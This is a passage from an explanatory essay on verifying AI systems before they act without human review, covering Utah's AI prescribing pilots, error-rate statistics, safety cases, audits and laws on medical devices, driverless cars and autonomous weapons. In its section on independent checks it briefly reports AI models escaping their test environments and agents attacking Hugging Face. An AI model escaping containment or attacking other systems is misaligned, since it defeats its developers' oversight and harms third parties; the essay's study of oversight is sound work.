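Nolla Health's software has a harder job, because it diagnoses acne and chooses the treatment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review decisions after they are made, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

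The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes stricter conditions for such pilots. At first, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. The software can act without prior approval only after physicians have agreed with it at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases. It must also never have missed a "hard stop", a case it has to refuse or pass to a person. For Nolla, these include patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected. Later, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month, which differs from the weekly sample Bruce describes.

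The state's rules for restoring physician review are better than those in Doctronic's original agreement. If there is a severe injury or critical system failure, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, and its software immediately returns to full physician review. The software can prescribe only treatments that patients put on their skin, so most wrong choices should do little lasting damage.

Nolla's pilot is one of three that Utah announced in October 2026. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the pilots could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review.

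### What the stages can reveal

The rule of three gives the highest plausible error rate after a clean record. It is also useful to know how often reviewers would see at least one error if the true rate were 0.5%:

| Cases reviewed | Highest plausible error rate after no errors | Chance of seeing an error if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 39% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 92% |
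| 1,250 | 0.24% | 99.8% |

If the software's true error rate were 0.5%, it would probably make no errors with Nolla's first 100 patients. If it then treated 20,000 people, about 100 of them would get a wrong prescription. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream but probably not for a blood thinner.

Legion's first pass mark allows up to four disagreements in 250 requests. Software would have about an 89% chance of passing if physicians disagreed with it 1% of the time, a 44% chance at 2%, and a 3% chance at 4%. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both have failed, although Doctronic counted a request for more information as a disagreement and Legion may not.

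Once people check only a sample of the system's decisions, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases they check and hardly at all on the percentage. If a company handles 300 renewals a month, a 10% sample contains 30. Even if all 30 are right, the system's error rate could be almost 10%.

A company with 2,000 renewals a month would check 200 of them. Suppose an update raised the system's error rate from 0.5% to 2%. The sample would then contain about four errors instead of one, which might make a reviewer suspicious. But by then about 40 patients would have received a wrong renewal. It would be safer to run each update silently before using it and then review every decision for a while.

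None of these stages is likely to reveal a very rare disaster. If one renewal in 10,000 caused a serious injury, the chance of seeing even one among Doctronic's first 1,250 patients would be about 12%. Fixed limits that ordinary software can enforce, such as the ban on controlled substances, have to provide most of the protection against such rare harms.

### Is the physician's answer the right one?

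The calculations assume that reviewers recognise errors, but a physician's opinion is closer to what Auerbach and Sobel called a community standard than to ground truth.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with Doctronic's software as often as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the software decides much as physicians do, but it doesn't show that either is right. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish this comparison regularly under its *Regulatory Relief Process*.

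The comparison also affects where to set a pass mark. Suppose two physicians working separately would agree on 95% of renewals. Even a program that always gave the answer most physicians favoured would then agree with any one physician at most about 97% of the time. It could reach 98% only by luck or because the reviewers leaned towards its answer, so a very high agreement rate can be a warning sign.

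The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals judged them on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, the software and the physician may both approve a dangerous renewal, which the company will record as an agreement. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to patients' existing health records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Those records would help the software and give reviewers something to check it against.

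Patients' later health would be even better evidence. Doctronic has to report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. The state could compare hospital admissions among Doctronic's patients with admissions among similar patients whose doctors renewed the same medicines. It would need many more than 250 patients to detect a small difference.

Reviewers who see the software's answer first may also defer to it, as people who were given explanations did in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. A physician who has to approve 60 renewals before lunch, nearly all of them fine, has a strong incentive to skim.

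Suppose the software gets five of 250 renewals wrong, and physicians working alone would notice four of the errors. If, half the time, they accept the software's answer without thinking, they will notice only about two, and the error rate will appear to be 0.8% when it is really 2%. Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9% of its renewals and almost a third of its referrals, so they didn't accept everything. But nobody can tell from those figures how many errors they missed.

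A company can measure deference by having physicians decide some cases before they see the software's answer. It can also plant errors, for example by mixing 20 deliberately wrong recommendations into the physicians' work and stopping any that they approve from reaching a pharmacy. If the physicians catch 12 of the 20, or 60%, a clean record on 250 real cases supports an upper limit of 2% on the error rate instead of 1.2%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because physicians may catch an absurd dose and still miss a subtle drug interaction.

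Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law that would count a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician assessed "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient received it. This would seem to exclude approving a whole batch with one click, but it could not ensure that a tired physician would reject an incorrect output.

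### Suspension or a licence

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its members argued that every refill requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. They warned that without this judgement, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also objected to letting software approve renewals without a physician's review at the time of renewal.

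The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. They invited the board to review the results, and the two sides have since formed a working group.

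The state's reply defends the approval phase well but is much weaker on what comes next, because the state promises that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" without defining the term. The board's argument also has a gap. Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the software's long list of questions may be more thorough than current practice. The company has an interest in saying this, but the state could check it by measuring how often physicians' own renewals are wrong.

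In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) argues that medical AI should need a licence, as doctors do. A central authority would set common standards of competence, test systems against them before they practise, and continue to monitor them. An ordinary medical exam would not be enough, because a model can pass one and still invent facts, flatter the user or behave unpredictably with real patients. Bressman compares Utah's approach with American medicine before licensing standards were settled, when training varied widely and patients had little protection from unproven practitioners.

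Bressman also objects that companies are defining their own benchmarks and studying performance only after they start. Utah's AI office says that companies may propose benchmarks but officials have to approve them. That is a fair answer for Legion, whose pass marks are public, but less convincing for Doctronic, because officials approved an agreement that listed measurements without pass marks.

Licensing and staged handover are compatible, since doctors go through both. Utah's long-term options include a similar scheme, in which a "digital residency" monitored by the state would follow federally evaluated training. Bressman's proposal would mainly add a serious test before the first patient. Unlike a doctor's licence, which can last for a career, a software licence would have to specify the version and the job, because the model may change the next month.

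### Does this satisfy the precondition?

A staged handover still requires verification before the software gets the job. The software starts work before anyone has verified it, but it does not yet have the job as long as a physician really decides each case. During that stage, people still need evidence that the physician and the software are safe together. The demand to verify the software as an autonomous system applies when the company wants to send renewals to the pharmacy before a physician looks at them.

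Nolla's conditions nearly meet that demand. The treatments are mild, physicians must agree with the software at a stated rate, and full review resumes after a severe injury. Doctronic's original agreement did not meet it, because 250 patients spread over 192 medicines were too few to show that the software was safe for each kind of medicine. The agreement also required no particular result. Counting by group and requiring the state's approval fix part of the problem, but the state should still publish a pass mark before it lets any group move on.

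Gradual takeover becomes a way to avoid verification if physicians approve everything by habit, or if the company gains authority because a deadline has passed. Companies have a reason to encourage this, since every month of full review uses the physicians' time that the software is supposed to save.

Some jobs leave no time for a person to approve each decision, such as each use of the brakes in a self-driving car. The car's maker can run the software silently while a person drives, but then has to go almost directly to letting it act. The evidence from silent running, simulation and proof has to be strong enough to justify that step, because the first wrong decision could kill someone.

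## Who should check the system, and what does the law require?

A carmaker that moves from silent running to driverless operation has to judge whether its evidence is strong enough, and it gains the most from deciding that it is. The buyer, an independent tester or the state could make that judgement instead. Who makes it by law depends on the type of machine.

### Why the maker's own evidence may not be enough

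The maker usually knows the system best and has the best equipment for testing it, but every month of testing delays its income. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their test environments. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

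The maker also controls what other people learn about the system. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's approval. Bad readings from a single sensor set it off on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on by mistake in a simulator, while official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration about this result. The agency had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees, and it certified the aircraft without independently checking the part that failed.

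Outsiders often can't repeat the maker's tests. They may not have the test cases, or the maker may have withdrawn the version it tested. Makers can legitimately keep test cases secret, because a developer who has seen them can train a system to pass. But they could still show the cases to a reviewer in confidence.

The reviewer would not have to repeat everything. If the maker had marked 5% of its test results wrongly, a reviewer who re-marked 100 of them would have a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. For this to work, the reviewer has to choose the 100 at random and have the original photographs or emails as well as the maker's verdicts.

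Buyers have a stronger interest in finding faults, but they may lack the money or access to do so. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report, criticises the freedom of large developers to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often less able to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm.

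Different organisations may need to check different parts of the work. For example, a software company can best show that its program follows the rules for paying benefits. The benefits agency should know whether those rules identify the right people, and it can't leave that to the company. Someone independent of both has to check their evidence, at least where a mistake could ruin a claimant.

### What an independent check needs

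An independent reviewer needs access to the system, including its instructions and tools, and to records of how it has behaved. The reviewer also needs to be free to publish a bad result. If the maker can end the reviewer's access at any time, the reviewer has a reason to soften any criticism, even if the contract doesn't forbid it.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, argues that people working on safety depend on close contact with outside experts, and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to work this way. One of the three had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, when it investigated the agents' attack on Hugging Face. This is the researchers' own account, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. Still, an outside investigator depends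 heavily on insiders who know which records to ask for.

The reviewer also has to confirm that the version in use is the one that passed. This is fairly easy for software on the owner's machines. During the test, the reviewer uses a standard calculation to turn the file into a short code, called a hash, then repeats the calculation later and compares the codes. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. For the shop's refund model, the reviewer has to check the instructions and the payment program too. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the shop may have to trust the supplier's word or regularly send the same test emails and look for changes in the results.

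Britain's public tester, AISI, is capable but has no power to require any of this. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. Companies do not have to give AISI new models before release or disclose incidents, and no action is required if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

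The committee names ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Three of them are the lack of independent verification of safety claims, the lack of legal powers to obtain access, and the lack of legal powers to halt the use of a model. Verification would be much less useful without these powers, because a tester needs access to find a fault and legal authority to do more than report it.

California has given its government a larger role. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that under SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. These laws deal with severe risks from a model as a whole, so a company could comply fully and still not know how often the model wrongly refuses a refund.

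Independent experts are also hard to find because so many experts work for AI companies or soon will. *Trust but Verify* notes in its list of contributors that one writer has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. This doesn't show that either was biased, but a government that wants independent reviewers will probably have to pay enough to keep them.

### The safety case

A reviewer needs something definite to challenge, and engineers often provide it in a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case states a claim about a system in a particular use, gives the evidence, and explains in an argument why the evidence supports the claim. A very short one for the crossing at Hixon might read:

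- **Claim:** The barriers are down at least 8 seconds before any train arrives.
- **Argument:** The fastest permitted train takes 24 seconds to arrive after it strikes the treadle, and the warning lights and the lowering of the barriers together take 16.
- **Evidence:** A survey puts the treadle 1,000 yards away, and engineers timed 300 closings without finding a late one.

A reviewer could object that 300 closings support only a failure rate below 1%, which at 26 trains a day would allow a late closing about every four days. The reviewer could also ask what happens if the treadle breaks. It would be most useful to challenge the claim itself, because lowering the barriers on time did not protect the slow transporter that was already between them in 1968.

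The argument is the part of a safety case that people most often leave out. Feakins and colleagues describe a published safety case for AI that uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument linking the two. The claim follows from a model failing a hacking test only if the testers tried as hard as real attackers would and gave the model equally good tools. Without an argument, nobody has to defend those assumptions.

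A safety case should also begin with the design and continue until the owner retires the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that developers of advanced AI tend to write theirs just before release and base them on tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but they trust an aircraft mainly because of design decisions that made a crash less likely. Some risk always remains, and a named person has to accept it. British practice requires people to reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

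A safety case can turn into paperwork. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the manufacturer's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. People had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An independent adviser took part in the process but failed to stop it, so a second person's approval adds little assurance unless that person has tried to find faults.

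### Safety cases for advanced AI

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers of the most capable models write safety cases, both for their own decisions and for regulators. OpenAI took up part of the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. These guidelines would require structured safety documents before any major run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

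Bu (卜) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that the guidelines also have someone from another team write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Each of the senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. If a new discovery undermines the argument, the company has to activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

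Requiring a dissent is better than relying on two worried employees to send emails. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, so they share its interest in finishing the training run. The guidelines also concern training, and a company could have good reason to continue training a model but very little reason to let it renew prescriptions.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in a safety research group at York, doubts that safety engineers' methods can simply carry over to highly capable AI. Engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system, then state its operating domain. If they draw the boundary too tightly, nobody deals with some of the risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. Long argues that with advanced AI, these steps immediately run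 into unsolved scientific problems about what an agent is.

If an AI agent writes a program, runs it on another company's computer and persuades a second agent to help, the first agent's owner can't easily say which of these belong to "the system". The owner also can't list the conditions the agent will work in, because the agent partly chooses them.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to a rule that would halt a company's AI development whenever outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under strong pressure to let development continue, and would end up approving dangerous models. Westover wants direct limits on AI development while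 researchers work out how to assess the risk.

Both objections are much weaker for a narrow job. The shop can put the model, its instructions and the payment program inside the boundary, with customers and their emails outside. If a team cannot draw such a boundary for its own system, that is good evidence that the job is still too broad to verify.

### Four sets of rules

The law often leaves the decision to an organisation that wants the system to go ahead. These four sets of rules show how much this varies:

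| Rules | Who decides before use? | On what evidence? | What happens without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider, but an outside body for some biometric systems and for many medical devices | Tests suited to the intended purpose, a risk assessment and technical records | Nobody may lawfully sell the system, and authorities can order its withdrawal and impose fines |
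| US medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for most devices that carry a significant risk | Likeness to a device already on sale, or evidence that the new one is safe and effective | The maker can't lawfully sell it |
| Driverless cars in California | The Department of Motor Vehicles, and another state agency for paid rides | The maker's test summary and signed assurances about a stated operating domain | The state refuses or suspends the permit |
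| US federal agencies' high-impact AI | The agency that wants to use it | Tests before use and an impact assessment | The agency has to stop using it, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver |

#### Europe's AI Act

The AI Act bases its duties on a system's intended purpose, which the provider must state along with the conditions of use. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must test it against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance, but the Act does not set those thresholds. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, yet its provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the same company chooses the thresholds and judges whether the system meets them. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

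These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by safety laws, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Under a grace period for systems already on the market, a private employer could keep using software that went on sale before the deadline, even if the provider never met the new duties, as long as the design did not change significantly.

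Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time. The delay gives companies longer to prepare, but until at least the end of 2027 job applicants will keep facing systems that the Act classes as high-risk, without the checks lawmakers thought necessary.

#### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA comes closest to requiring verification for a narrow purpose. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. The maker had set pass marks before testing it on 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The software's results were compared with an independent centre's grading of more detailed images of the same eyes. It caught about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly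 cleared about 90% of the others. The authorisation covered only adults not yet diagnosed with retinopathy and photographs from a particular camera.

For many devices, the maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which may not require a clinical trial. If the evidence for the older device was weak, the evidence for the new one can be weak too. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from FDA review, provided that clinicians can examine the basis for its advice themselves.

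American law also has a sensible way to handle frequent updates. A maker can submit a plan to the FDA that describes future changes and how the maker will test each one. If the agency approves it, those changes don't need a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one. For its prescription pilots, Utah instead agreed not to enforce some of its own rules.

#### Driverless cars in California

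The federal government does not approve a driverless car's software before it goes on the road. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. California also requires permits, and its 2018 rules distinguish between testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. For public use, the maker must state the operating domain, summarise its tests there, and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside that domain and is safe for the state's roads.

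This relies heavily on the maker's honesty. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said that the company had not at first shown officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators. The state could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate, but it acted only after someone had been badly hurt.

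Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a clearer standard. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver's safety record, but harder to check.

#### Federal agencies in the United States

White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies that use AI as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results the agency expects in the real world. The agency must also write an impact assessment stating the system's purpose and expected benefits, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. If the supplier won't provide the model or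 its data, the agency can test the system by sending it queries and examining the answers.

A review like this could have caught Robodebt's averaging. But the reviewer still works for the agency, and Australian officials had ignored better-placed critics. The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement after a written assessment, for instance if meeting it would seriously obstruct the agency's work. It does not cover national security systems, and it would not have covered Michigan's unemployment system because a state ran it.

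### Weapons

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Autonomous weapons are the hardest case for verification in advance because a wrong decision can kill people, enemies try to cause mistakes, and governments keep most of the evidence secret.

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. Under it, the department sets the standard, does the testing and grants the exceptions. Weapons must let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The evidence must include realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and the officials can refuse approval if the evidence is lacking. The deputy secretary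 can waive their review when the military need is urgent.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Lawyers reviewing a rifle can mostly assume that a soldier will choose the target, but for an autonomous weapon they need to know how well it chooses targets and under which conditions. Their review therefore depends on the engineers' tests. Each state reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results.

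No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The current group of experts had a mandate to finish its work in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026, and the UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Drafts before the group would limit the targets a weapon may attack, the area it covers and how long it operates. These limits amount to an operating domain and would also make testing easier.

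#### Telling fighters from civilians

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. They also protect fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Detecting a rifle on camera is therefore not enough to establish that a person may lawfully be attacked, because a farmer may carry one to guard sheep, and a fighter may have just put his down to surrender.

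Even a very accurate system could do terrible harm. In a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, a weapon that recognises 99% of fighters and mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters would select 99 fighters and 99 civilians. For 99% of its targets to be fighters, it could mistake only about one civilian in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is this low would take a test on about 30,000 civilians without a single mistake.

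The test would also have to be realistic. On a firing range, the testers know which actors are playing fighters and which are playing civilians. In a real town, an army may never learn whom it killed, and its own reports may count the dead as fighters. Enemies will also change their clothes and behaviour once they learn how the weapon identifies them. Nobody can currently verify in advance that a weapon will tell fighters from civilians in an ordinary town.

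To show that a machine obeys the laws of war better than soldiers do, an army would need to know both error rates in similar conditions, and it usually knows neither. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually do better, partly because a machine doesn't have to shoot first to save itself. That is possible, and soldiers do kill civilians by mistake.

Weapons that attack only certain objects are easier to test. A ship's defensive gun can fire at anything small that approaches at the speed of a missile, and engineers can test it by launching hundreds of target drones at it over an empty sea. Such weapons can still hit the wrong target. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Britain's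 Ministry of Defence found that the criteria for recognising these missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of just those Iraq was likely to have. The computer had applied its criteria correctly, so this was a failure of validation.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement to let the Defense Department use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might prove necessary for national defence, but said that the leading AI systems were not yet reliable enough. According to the statement, the department insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. A supplier that calls its own product unfit for a job gives up sales, which makes the warning more credible than a sales claim, although Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to protect. The statement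 included no failure rates, so outsiders could not check the judgement.
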